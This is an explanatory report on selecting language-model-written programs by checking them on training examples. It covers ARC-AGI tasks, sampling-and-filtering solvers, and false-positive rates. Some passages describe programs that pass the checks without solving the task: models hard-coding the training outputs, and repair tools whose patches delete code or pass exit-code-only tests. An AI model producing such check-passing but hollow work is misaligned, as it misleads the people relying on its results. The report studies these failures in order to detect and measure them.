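# Selecting Programs Written by Language Models by Checking Them on Training Examples

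## From a few examples to a program for new inputs

Programming by example means writing a program from a few inputs and their correct outputs, with no description in words of what the program should do. The program has to reproduce the given outputs and also work on new inputs. A large language model, which is a system trained on text and code to continue the text it receives, can write dozens or thousands of programs for the same examples. A computer runs each of them, and a program that reproduces the examples is then used on the new inputs. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the examples, so a program can pass it and still give a wrong output on the next input.

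Li and Ellis (2024) state the task formally in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* Given inputs X₁, …, Xₙ with outputs Y₁, …, Yₙ, the solver looks for a program f, in some programming language, such that f(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every i. It succeeds if f(X′ⱼ) = Y′ⱼ for every further input X′ⱼ. The solver never sees the outputs Y′ⱼ, so it can check a program's outputs only against Y₁, …, Yₙ when selecting one.

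The idea is older than language models. The best-known earlier system is FlashFill, which fills in a spreadsheet column after the user has typed a few entries. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described the method, and Microsoft shipped it in Excel 2013. FlashFill writes its programs in a small language made for operations such as cutting out and joining pieces of text, which keeps the search manageable. Language models usually write Python instead. Python can express any computation, so it can be used for tasks that FlashFill's language can't handle, but many more Python programs fit the examples by accident.

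### ARC-AGI tasks

A common test bed is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is a collection of grid puzzles. Chollet (2019) proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as a test of how efficiently a person or machine learns something new. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) call it a canonical example of programming by example.

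Each task has its own unstated rule for turning an input grid into an output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files write as the digits 0 to 9. The solver gets a few *training pairs*, each an input grid with its correct output. A task typically has two to five pairs, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the median as three. The solver also gets one or more *test inputs*, usually one, and must construct the output for each, including its height and width. An answer with any wrong cell is counted as wrong.

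The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, contains a small example. Each input is a 2 by 2 grid with one coloured cell and three blank ones, and the output fills the whole grid with that colour. The three training pairs use colours 1, 4 and 6. The test input has colour 8, in a corner that was blank in all three training inputs. A program that hard-codes colours 1, 4 and 6 would reproduce the training pairs but fail on the test input.

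Chollet's original rules gave solvers three tries at each test input, because a task might be slightly ambiguous or a person might make a mistake while filling in the grid. The limit is now two, according to the task repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, although the same page still lists three further down.

The 2019 collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its March 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, both use this format. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that they wanted a replacement because nearly half the original tasks might be solvable with computing power and little reasoning. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs.

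ARC-AGI-2 tasks have larger grids and more objects than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and they tend to combine several rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, shapes go to the left or right side depending on a cue such as the colour of their outline. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 5 minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 task, though Chollet and colleagues report a lower average for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes, from their test sessions. The increase in difficulty was at first much greater for machines. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the best competition entry had reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2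 tasks.

### Sort or reverse

A task with short lists of numbers in place of grids is easier to check by hand. Its three training pairs are:

- [2,1] → [1,2]
- [3,2,1] → [1,2,3]
- [5,4] → [4,5]

The test input is [2,3,1]. The table gives the outputs of four programs that a language model might write.

| Program | [2,1] | [3,2,1] | [5,4] | Test input [2,3,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort from low to high | [1,2] | [1,2,3] | [4,5] | [1,2,3] |
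| Reverse the list | [1,2] | [1,2,3] | [4,5] | [1,3,2] |
| Look the input up in a table of the three pairs | [1,2] | [1,2,3] | [4,5] | no answer |
| Move the first number to the end | [1,2] | [2,1,3] | [4,5] | [3,1,2] |

Sorting, reversing and the lookup table all reproduce the three training pairs, but each gives a different output on the test input. Sorting and reversing agree on the training inputs because every one of them runs from high to low, so reversing it also sorts it. More pairs of that kind would not separate the two programs, but one pair with its input in some other order would. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, call an input on which rival programs behave differently a distinguishing input. They suggest showing it to the user, who can supply the right output and so add another example.

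Gulwani describes a user on an Excel help forum who wanted to extract a phone-number-like code from lines of text. An expert's first formula took the twelve characters after a closing bracket. It worked on the examples in the question but failed on another row, which the user then posted. The second formula counted characters on either side of the first hyphen, and it also failed on a new row. The third looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and it worked on the whole sheet.

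An ARC solver gets a fixed set of training pairs, cannot ask for more, and must answer the test input without learning the correct output. In 2019, Chollet called this one of the format's weaknesses and suggested that a better test might let the solver ask for new inputs and receive feedback on its answers.

Real ARC tasks leave the same kind of gap, sometimes by design. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), an AI company's account of its own solver, describes a task in which all three training inputs contain a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that stops short of the grid's full height. Another has a green line with the pattern on its right. People quickly see that the colour and the side do not matter, but a program that searches for a red line fits the training pairs as well as one that searches for any line.

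### Terms

Suppose the intended rule in the list task is "sort", so the hidden output is [1,2,3]. All four programs in the table are *candidate programs*, which are programs the model wrote as attempts at the task. A *passing program* is a candidate that gives the correct output on every training pair. Here, sorting, reversing and the lookup table all pass. A *false positive* is a passing program that gives a wrong output on a test input. Reversing is a false positive, and so is the lookup table, because a missing answer counts as wrong.

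The lookup table is also a *hard-coded program*, meaning that it stores the outputs of the training pairs instead of computing them by a rule. Older systems such as FlashFill had to guard against this too. FlashFill can handle different examples in different branches of a program, and Gulwani notes that a program with one branch per example would satisfy every example but would not generalise to new inputs. His algorithm therefore looks for as few branches as it can.

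If the setter had meant "reverse", the hidden output would be [1,3,2] and sorting would be the false positive. Neither the text of the programs nor the training pairs can show which rule the setter meant. If two answers are allowed, a solver could submit both [1,2,3] and [1,3,2] and be right in either case, but that works only if there are at most two plausible answers.

A program with the wrong rule can pass even the test input. For example, a program that finds the smallest and largest numbers in the list and counts up from one to the other passes all three training pairs. It also returns [1,2,3] on the test input, so it scores as correct, but on [5,2] it would return [2,3,4,5]. A false positive is defined here as a passing program that is wrong on the task's own test inputs, so some passing programs with the wrong rule are not counted.

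Moving the first number to the end fails on [3,2,1] but solves the other two training pairs. Its *training score*, which measures how well a candidate does on the training pairs, is two out of three if only whole pairs count, or five out of seven with partial credit for each number in the right place. If no other candidate has scored higher so far, it is the *best-so-far program*. The solver may then ask the model for a *revision* by showing it the failed pair and requesting a corrected program. The *budget* is the number of candidates or rounds of revision that the solver can use on one task.

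*Oracle accuracy* is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate gives the correct test output, whether or not the solver chooses it. In the list task, the sorting program is among the candidates, so the task counts towards oracle accuracy even if the solver submits the reversing program's output. On a set of text-editing tasks, Li and Ellis found a correct program among the candidates for 88% of tasks, and their method picked a correct one for 82%. For the 6% of tasks that make up the difference, the method picked a false positive even though the model had written a correct program.

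### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Writers use "false-positive rate" for both the share of passing programs that are wrong and the chance that a wrong program passes. Statisticians usually keep the term for the second quantity and call the first the false discovery rate. In this report, *false-positive share* means the first quantity.

The list task shows the difference if we add a fifth candidate that returns its input unchanged. Three of the five candidates then pass and two of those are wrong, so the false-positive share is two thirds. Four of the five are wrong and two of those pass, so the chance that a wrong program passes is one half.

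With realistic numbers the two can lie much further apart. Let c be the share of all candidates that are correct and w the chance that a wrong candidate passes, and assume that every correct candidate passes. Then

false-positive share = (1 − c)w / (c + (1 − c)w).

Suppose 1% of wrong programs pass the training pairs (w = 1%) and the model writes 1,000 candidates. If 10 of them are correct, about 10 of the 990 wrong ones also pass, so about half of the passing programs are wrong. If 500 are correct, only about 5 wrong ones pass, and the false-positive share is about 1%. The training pairs are equally strict in both cases, but the false-positive share is lower in the second because the model writes correct programs more often.

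The false-positive share is useful for deciding whether to trust a program that passes. However, it is specific to a model and a set of tasks, and it can rise on harder tasks simply because correct programs are rarer. The chance that a wrong program passes is a better measure of the training pairs themselves, but it also depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 9% of the samples that fit the training examples are false positives, which is a false-positive share.

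### Visible pairs and visible tasks

"Training" and "test" also have two meanings in this field, one within a task and one across a benchmark. Within a task, the solver sees the training pairs but not the correct outputs for the test inputs. Across a benchmark, whole tasks are either public or private. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize holds back two more sets of 120 tasks, one for testing commercial models over the internet and one for the final scoring of its competition. Every task in all four sets has its own training pairs and test inputs, so a solver working on a private task still sees that task's training pairs. A developer who opens a public task file can also read the answers to its test inputs.

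At the level of pairs, a system can choose "reverse" when the rule was "sort", and keeping the task private beforehand doesn't prevent this. At the level of tasks, developers may adjust a whole system, including its prompts and selection rules, until it suits the tasks they keep testing it on. ARC Prize asks developers not to study the public evaluation tasks or repeatedly modify an algorithm based on its evaluation score.

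Private tasks can leak in the same way, a little at a time. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed very little, but together the scores could lead participants to fit their entries to the peculiarities of those tasks.

Training on very many similar tasks can also prepare a model well for a private task it has not seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their makers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

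## Generating, running and filtering candidate programs

Solvers that write and check programs differ in many details, but most of them use the same basic loop:

```
function solve(training_pairs, test_input, budget):
    prompt = instructions + training_pairs
    passing = []
    failed = []

    repeat budget times:
        program = sample(model, prompt)
        outputs = run program on every training input
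                  (in a sandbox, with time and memory limits)
        if outputs equal all the correct outputs:
            add program to passing
        else:
            add program to failed

    if passing is not empty:
        chosen = choose from passing
    else:
        chosen = fallback(failed)

    return run chosen on test_input (in the sandbox)
```

For the list task above, the prompt would contain the three training pairs and ask for a Python function that turns each input into its output. One reply might be a function that returns `sorted(x)`, and another a function that returns `x[::-1]`, which reverses the list. The replies differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. When the temperature is near zero, the model writes almost the same program every time, so generating 1,000 candidates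 is hardly better than generating one.

Grids take more preparation. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) wrote each ARC grid as an array of digits, stated which colour each digit stood for, and sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Their prompt also included two example tasks with the rule written out.

A program is discarded if even one cell in one of its grids differs from the correct output. Wang and colleagues stop at the first passing program and use it. Other solvers use their whole budget and then choose among all the passing programs, for instance by a vote over their outputs for the test input.

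### Running unknown code

Nobody reads a candidate program before it runs, and it may crash, loop forever, fill the computer's memory or delete files. The solver therefore runs it in a *sandbox*, a separate process or virtual machine with limits on running time, memory and access to files and the network. If a program exceeds a limit, the sandbox stops it and the solver treats it as a failure.

Running the programs can be one of the more troublesome parts of the system. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work by a two-person team on ARC-AGI-2. Time limits dealt with infinite loops, but memory use was harder to control. The team tried to stop any process that exceeded a memory threshold, but this was difficult with many programs running in parallel, and the software that ran them kept failing unexpectedly, even during competition submissions.

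Trelis also threw out programs whose output had a size or colours that an ARC grid cannot have. On the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, few programs produced a valid grid. The share of attempts that contained no valid program also depended on the model. It was more than half in many runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, and 10% or less with the Qwen 3 models.

### When nothing passes

On ARC a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so a solver with no passing program may as well guess. In a spreadsheet or a payroll system, returning nothing would often be better. Wang and colleagues first ask the model to revise its programs for a fixed number of rounds. If none passes by then, they use the program that gets the most training pairs right.

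Counting the training pairs that each candidate gets entirely right doesn't help much when every candidate scores zero. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) instead counts the wrong cells in each output. For each training pair, he ranks the candidates from fewest wrong cells to most. He then takes the geometric mean of each candidate's ranks and gives its test output a vote worth one divided by that mean. For example, a candidate ranked first, fourth and second on three pairs has a mean rank of ∛(1 × 4 × 2) = 2, so its output gets half a vote.

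In many ARC tasks most of the grid stays the same, so a program that changes nothing has few wrong cells and does well on this measure. Greenblatt therefore rejects any output identical to the test input, which is never the right answer in ARC. He found that this rule mattered more than one might expect and that the other details of the fallback made little difference.

### Why finding a program is harder than checking one

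An ARC grid has at most 900 cells, so checking a candidate on three training pairs means running a short program three times and comparing at most 2,700 cells. An ordinary computer usually does this in well under a second. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes a solver that searches for programs without a neural network, so none of its cost comes from running a language model. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per task, which costs $0.000035, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks.

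Checking every possible program is difficult because there are so many. Suppose a small language has 100 operations and a program is a chain of them. There are 100⁵, or ten billion, chains of five operations, and a computer that checks a million per second would finish in about three hours. Checking all chains of ten operations would take about three million years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls this combinatorial explosion the bottleneck of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification.

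A language model helps because it has seen a great deal of code, and the training pairs in the prompt make it much more likely to write some programs than others. Greenblatt points out that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work at all, so the model's programs must already be fairly close to the right one. But each one costs far more than a random program. Wang and colleagues put the cost of testing one idea for a rule at up to $1.50, for eight programs and two rounds of revision. That is roughly six cents per program, counting revised versions, and nearly all of it pays for the model to generate the code.

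Language models guess better programs than brute-force search does, but each guess takes more compute, and at first they had no clear advantage overall. At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues wrote that program writing with language models had no decisive lead over brute-force search, since both scored in the 40% range on ARC-AGI-1. On harder tasks, even strong models may rarely find a correct program. Trelis spent thousands of dollars sampling from models such as GPT-5 to build a collection of programs, but found programs that were correct on both the training pairs and the test inputs for only eight of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks.

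### What code adds to a predicted answer

A model can also write the output grid directly instead of writing a program. Researchers call this *transduction*, and they call it *induction* when the solver first looks for a rule and then applies it. The solver can check a program by running it on the training inputs and comparing the results with the training outputs, but it has no such check for a directly predicted grid. Even if the model correctly predicted a training output when asked, that would be only weak evidence that its separate prediction for the test input is correct.

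Another advantage of code is that a program carries out its steps exactly, while a model that writes out 900 digits can get one wrong and fail the task. A failed program also produces an error message or a wrong grid, which the model can use to revise it.

Wang and colleagues tested how much writing code helps by giving GPT-4 human-written descriptions of the rules for 100 ARC tasks. GPT-4 solved 19% of the tasks when it predicted the output grid directly from the description. It solved 38% when it wrote eight programs from the same description, and 45% when it also revised them after seeing their errors. So GPT-4 could often write a program for a rule that it failed to carry out directly. Part of the gain presumably came from having eight attempts and a way to check them, but a solver that predicts grids directly can't check its answers this way.

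Some tasks are poorly suited to code. Wang and colleagues describe one in which the solver must find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular pattern. GPT-4 failed to program this even with a correct description, and Wang and colleagues judged it hard for people to program too. One of the two Trelis team members wrote a program for an ARC-AGI-2 task by hand and found it much harder than solving the task by clicking on cells. Induction and transduction also tend to solve different tasks, which is why several of the best systems in Chollet and colleagues' survey combine them.

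### Hypothesis Search

*Hypothesis Search* was an early test of generating, running and filtering programs with a large language model. Wang and colleagues split the work into two stages because they thought a model might find a rule more easily in words than in code. GPT-4 first wrote 64 possible rules for each task in plain English. Checking them all would have cost up to $96 per task at the prices they paid, so GPT-4 condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of those rules, 64 in total, and had up to three rounds to revise the programs that failed.

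They ran this on 100 tasks drawn at random from the public ARC training set, with one answer per test input. The table gives their results.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the output grid directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs, without first writing rules | 23% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 rules, condenses them to 8, then writes programs | 30% |
| A person picks a correct rule from GPT-4's 64, then GPT-4 writes programs | 33% |
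| People write the rule, then GPT-4 writes programs | 45% |

The full automatic method solved 30% of the tasks, against 17% for direct prediction. It is less clear how much of this gain came from stating the rule in words. Before any revision, programs written from condensed rules solved 24%, only one task more than programs written without rules. Three rounds of revision raised this to 30%, but the paper does not describe such revision for the version without rules. The rules seem to have helped more on two easier collections. On tasks with lists of numbers, like the sorting example, accuracy was 31% with direct prediction, 59% with programs alone and 69% with rules and programs. On one-dimensional versions of ARC tasks, the figures were 39.6%, 61.1% and 73.1%.

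In the experiment with human selection, GPT-4 wrote a correct rule among its 64 candidates for 49 of the 100 ARC tasks, and it turned that rule into a working program for 33 of them. For the other 51 tasks, none of the rules was correct, so writing more programs from the same rules would not have helped much. Condensing the rules into summaries also caused some failures, because a summary could be too vague to program from or could leave out the correct rule.

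In these experiments Wang and colleagues saw a false positive on only one task. They therefore considered 33% a reasonable lower bound for what the method would achieve if it tested all 64 rules.

They also used 89 text-editing tasks and, following the custom for that collection, used every example as a training pair. GPT-4 produced a passing program for 94.3% of these tasks. Because they held back no examples, this figure does not measure accuracy on new inputs and is not comparable with the others.

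### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per task

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried the loop on a much larger scale. He had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, write about 8,000 programs for each ARC task. He compares this to AlphaCode, an earlier system that wrote up to a million programs for one programming problem. The work took him about six days and cost around $40,000 in model fees, much of it for trial runs.

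Greenblatt put most of his effort into the prompt, which had about 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o could accept images, but it misread the colours in grids larger than 12 by 12 and was poor even at 8 by 8. He therefore added several text descriptions of the grids. One labelled every cell as in a spreadsheet, with names such as A7 and B3. Another listed the connected shapes of each colour. A third listed the cells that changed between input and output. The prompt also contained hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, with one set for tasks where the grid's size stays the same and another for tasks where its size changes.

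For each task the system then did the following:

1. It sampled 5,120 programs, using four versions of the prompt.
2. If fewer than 32 of them passed, it took the 12 failed programs that came closest to the correct outputs. It showed GPT-4o what each had produced and asked for corrected versions, 3,040 in all.
3. It ran every passing program on the test input and submitted the three most common outputs.

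This method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks. With two answers per test input instead of three, it solved 48%, so the third answer added little. On 100 of the easier public training tasks, which Greenblatt had held out while adjusting the prompts, it solved 72% with three answers and 70% with two. He gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for samples of this size, so the true figure for evaluation tasks could easily be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

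He also measured what each part contributed on the evaluation tasks:

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Last prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Last prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, with revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. For k programs from the last prompt, the share of tasks solved was therefore roughly

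30% + 3% × log₂(k / 1,024).

This gives 50% at about 100,000 programs, which is also Greenblatt's estimate of what the last prompt would have needed without revision. The first prompt would have needed about 1.5 million. One round of revision, which used 3,040 programs, therefore gave the same improvement as more than 90,000 additional first attempts would have. This surprised Greenblatt. He estimates that revision solved about a fifth of the 63% of tasks that the first attempts had missed, which accounts for the rise from 37% to 50%.

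The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it eventually gives more than 100%. It also implies very large costs well before then. Greenblatt calculated that his method would need about two million programs per task to reach 70%, on the doubtful assumption that revision kept fixing a fifth of the failures. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks.

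### The "state of the art" claim

The "SoTA" in the title of Greenblatt's post stands for "state of the art", the best result so far. He had compared his 50% on the public evaluation tasks with an earlier best of 34% on the private tasks. Commenters pointed out that the earlier system had scored 52% on the public tasks and that another system had reached at least 60% there. His system had also used more than 1,000 times as much computing power per task as earlier work. Greenblatt agreed with the criticism, wrote that he would not have made the claim if he had known the earlier public score, and added a correction to the post.

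The comparison still left open whether the older systems were good in general or only fitted the public tasks. GPT-4o raised a similar worry, because its training data very likely included the public tasks and their answers. ARC Prize soon had evidence on both points from 100 new "semi-private" tasks, which it does not publish but does send to commercial models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) gives these scores:

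| System | Public evaluation tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| 2020 competition winner (brute-force search) | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, direct prediction | 9% | 5% |

Greenblatt used fewer programs for this run, which probably explains much of the drop from 48%. His score was the same on tasks that GPT-4o could not have seen, so memorised answers probably mattered little. The brute-force system lost more than half its score. ARC Prize was unsure why, but its possible explanations included overfitting to the public tasks and a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

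His system was therefore the best of those that ARC Prize had tested on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize had not tested MindsAI on them, a team that scored 33% on the private tasks in 2023 and reached 55.5% by the end of the 2024 competition, so the ranking does not show which method was best overall. The comparison with GPT-4o's direct answers is more informative, because the same model went from 5% to 43% when it could write thousands of programs and a computer could check them, although the better prompts and the second answer also contributed.

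Newer systems have surpassed both *Hypothesis Search* and Greenblatt's system. Six months after Greenblatt's post, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Faisal reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize tests commercial models on these two benchmarks, by default it asks for the output grid directly and does not let the model run code, so the scores it now publishes for them do not come from a program-checking loop.

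Developers still use the loop in their systems, and not only for grid puzzles with fixed examples. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, apply it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Their system has a model write each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the moves so far, and uses it to plan the next ones. The training pairs are the system's own past moves and their results, so it can collect more whenever two programs make different predictions.

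## Programs that pass every visible example and still fail

There are four common reasons why a passing program gives a wrong output on a test input:

- Several rules fit the training pairs, and the program follows the wrong one.
- The program stores the training outputs instead of computing them.
- Part of the program never runs on the training pairs, so a mistake there goes unnoticed.
- The test input varies something that stayed the same in all the training pairs.

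These reasons overlap. In the list task, for example, reversing the list is a wrong rule, but it passes because every training list runs from high to low.

### Wrong rules that fit

Li and colleagues show five false positives that their ARC solver produced. One is for task 009d5c81, whose grids contain a purple shape and a blue one. The program removes the blue shape and recolours the purple one according to its size: yellow for up to 10 cells, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange for more. This gives the right output for every training pair but not for the test input. Such a match is easy to get by accident, because if three training grids contain shapes of three different sizes, some set of cut-offs will produce the right colours whatever the real rule is.

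The program for task 25094a63 looks for 5 by 5 squares of a single colour and turns them yellow. Larger blocks also turn yellow, because 5 by 5 squares cover them completely, but a block only four cells wide doesn't change. The general idea may well be right, but five is probably just one of several minimum sizes that fit the training pairs.

The program for task d56f2372 follows a different rule from the one in its opening comment, so anyone judging it by the comment would not be judging the rule that passed. The comment describes the output as the smallest symmetric shape that could contain all the others. The code checks whether each shape stays the same when flipped top to bottom or left to right, and keeps the largest one that does.

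A program can also fail when its comment describes the task sensibly. For task e95e3d8e, the comment describes restoring a repeating pattern partly covered by black squares, as a person might. The program still gets the test input wrong, probably because of a mistake in how it finds or copies the repeats.

### Stored outputs

A hard-coded program can pass every training example without containing any rule. Trelis estimates that roughly 5–20% of the Python programs in its experiments had output values written into the code. The most extreme ones matched each training input to its stored output.

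Hard-coded programs are difficult to remove. Trelis started from a method by Pourcel and colleagues that filters out programs containing the output grids directly, but a simple text filter missed programs that stored an output in several blocks. Many programs were also only partly hard-coded. A correct program may need some fixed values, such as a particular colour or a small pattern that belongs in every output, so a program should not be rejected just because it contains constants.

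Trelis briefly tried to detect hard-coding with language models and with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, but neither helped. Lewis Hemens, one of the two team members, then built a small classifier that detected hard-coding from features of a program's code. Trelis describes its precision (the share of flagged programs that were hard-coded) and recall (the share of hard-coded programs it flagged) as reasonable. The team used the classifier to clean its training data and to give suspect programs less weight in the vote on an answer. It kept them in the vote because hard-coded programs sometimes gave the right output.

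### Code that never runs

The following program for the list task sorts a list if its first number is also its largest, and otherwise returns the list unchanged:

```
def f(x):
    if x[0] == max(x):
        return sorted(x)
    return x
```

All three training lists, [2,1], [3,2,1] and [5,4], begin with their largest number, so the program sorts them correctly without reaching its last line. It would pass these examples whatever instruction that line contained. On the test input [2,3,1], the program does reach the last line, and it returns [2,3,1] instead of [1,2,3].

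The same thing can happen with colours. Li and colleagues print a program that rotates a pattern one way if its top-left corner is blue, rotates it the other way if the corner is green, and stops with an error for any other colour. If every training grid had a blue corner, the training pairs would test only the rotation for blue.

Software developers look for such gaps by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during its tests. A solver could measure coverage for each candidate with little extra computation, but a program with high coverage can still implement the wrong rule. For example, the program that reverses the list has only one line, which runs on every training pair.

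### The dividing line in task 1ae2feb7

The puzzle with the red dividing line, described earlier, is task 1ae2feb7 in ARC-AGI-2. A program could apply the intended rule correctly to grids like the training inputs and still fail on the test inputs with the yellow line and the green line.

Suppose a program may or may not require each of three conditions: the line is red, it runs the full height of the grid, and the pattern is on the left. That gives eight possible programs, all of which pass the training pairs. The input with the yellow line needs a program that accepts other colours and shorter lines, and the input with the green line needs one that accepts other colours and a pattern on the right. Only the program with none of the three requirements gets both inputs right. If a model writes a program that accepts other colours but still requires a full-height line, it has made a good generalisation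 but will fail the task.

Imbue calls ARC tasks "heavily under-constrained" because infinitely many programs fit the training pairs but give different outputs on the test inputs. Its solver scores programs somewhat higher if they seem likely to work on the test inputs. A solver could not safely ignore colour in every task, because in other ARC tasks colour determines the correct output.

Some of these failures are easy to detect. A program that searches for a red line and finds none may crash or return the grid unchanged, and a solver can detect either result without knowing the correct output. The solver gets no such warning when a program runs normally but draws the wrong pattern.

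### How often it happens on ARC tasks

The 9% false-positive share comes from Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model further on 100,000 artificial ARC-like tasks with Python solutions, then had it write programs for the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They kept the programs that fitted the training pairs and compared those programs' test outputs with the correct ones.

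According to the paper, about half of that 9% belonged to tasks on which most of the passing programs were correct. A majority vote on those tasks would remove the false positives. The chart's caption counts tasks instead of programs, and says that about half of the tasks with any false positives had a false-positive share below 50%. Both statements may be true, but in general the two figures can differ widely, because easy tasks usually have many more passing programs than hard ones.

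For example, suppose a model writes 900 passing programs for an easy task, of which 9 are wrong, and 10 passing programs for a hard task, of which 8 are wrong. Counting all programs together gives a false-positive share of 17 out of 910, or about 2%. Averaging the shares for the two tasks (1% and 80%) gives about 40%. The 2% figure describes a typical passing program, but the 40% figure is more useful to someone who has to pick an answer for each task.

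Trelis's 5–20% uses yet another denominator, all the programs written, including those that failed. The hard-coded share of the passing programs also depends on how many correct ones the model writes. If 50 hard-coded programs and 20 correct ones pass, 71% of the passing programs are hard-coded. With 500 correct ones, the share falls to 9%.

The model and the tasks also matter. Wang and colleagues' single false positive is hard to compare with the 9% because they counted tasks, generated far fewer programs for each and used an easier set. Li and colleagues' best model of this kind solved about 19% of the evaluation tasks with up to 2,048 programs each, so the 9% comes mostly from tasks the model could solve. It is a poor guide to ARC-AGI-2, where correct programs were rarer and some test inputs, like those of task 1ae2feb7, differ from the training pairs in several ways at once.

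### Software patches that pass the tests

Software developers met this problem well before language models wrote much code. A test suite contains inputs and checks on the results, so it serves the same purpose as the training pairs. In *automated program repair*, a tool takes a program with a bug and a test suite that exposes it, tries many small changes, and keeps one that makes all the tests pass. *ComPass* (2026) uses the field's standard terms for the results. A *plausible* patch passes the test suite. A plausible patch is *correct* if it also behaves the same as the developer's intended fix, and *overfitting* if it doesn't. An overfitting patch corresponds to a false positive.

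Around 2012, the results of such tools looked impressive. One of them, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked what the published patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, actually did. The table counts bugs, and its last row is for Kali, a tool they built for comparison.

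| Tool | Bugs tried | Reported as fixed | Some patch gives correct outputs on all the tests | Some patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes failed when Qi and colleagues checked the programs' outputs. Some of the original tests had checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally means that no error occurred, so a patched program could print a wrong answer, or nothing, and still pass. These patches passed because the check was weaker than its users believed. They were not really false positives, since they did not reproduce even the visible examples.

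With proper checks, GenProg still had passing patches for 18 bugs, but correct patches for only two of them. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Such a patch can pass the tests if the bug is in a feature that they hardly use. Some of the deletions removed features that users wanted, and others opened new security holes. Kali, which can only remove code, for instance by deleting a line or forcing a condition to be true or false, did at least as well as the other three tools.

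Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on those bugs. It found no patches. The stronger tests had removed the false positives but had not led GenProg to correct patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could generate few correct patches. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of those.

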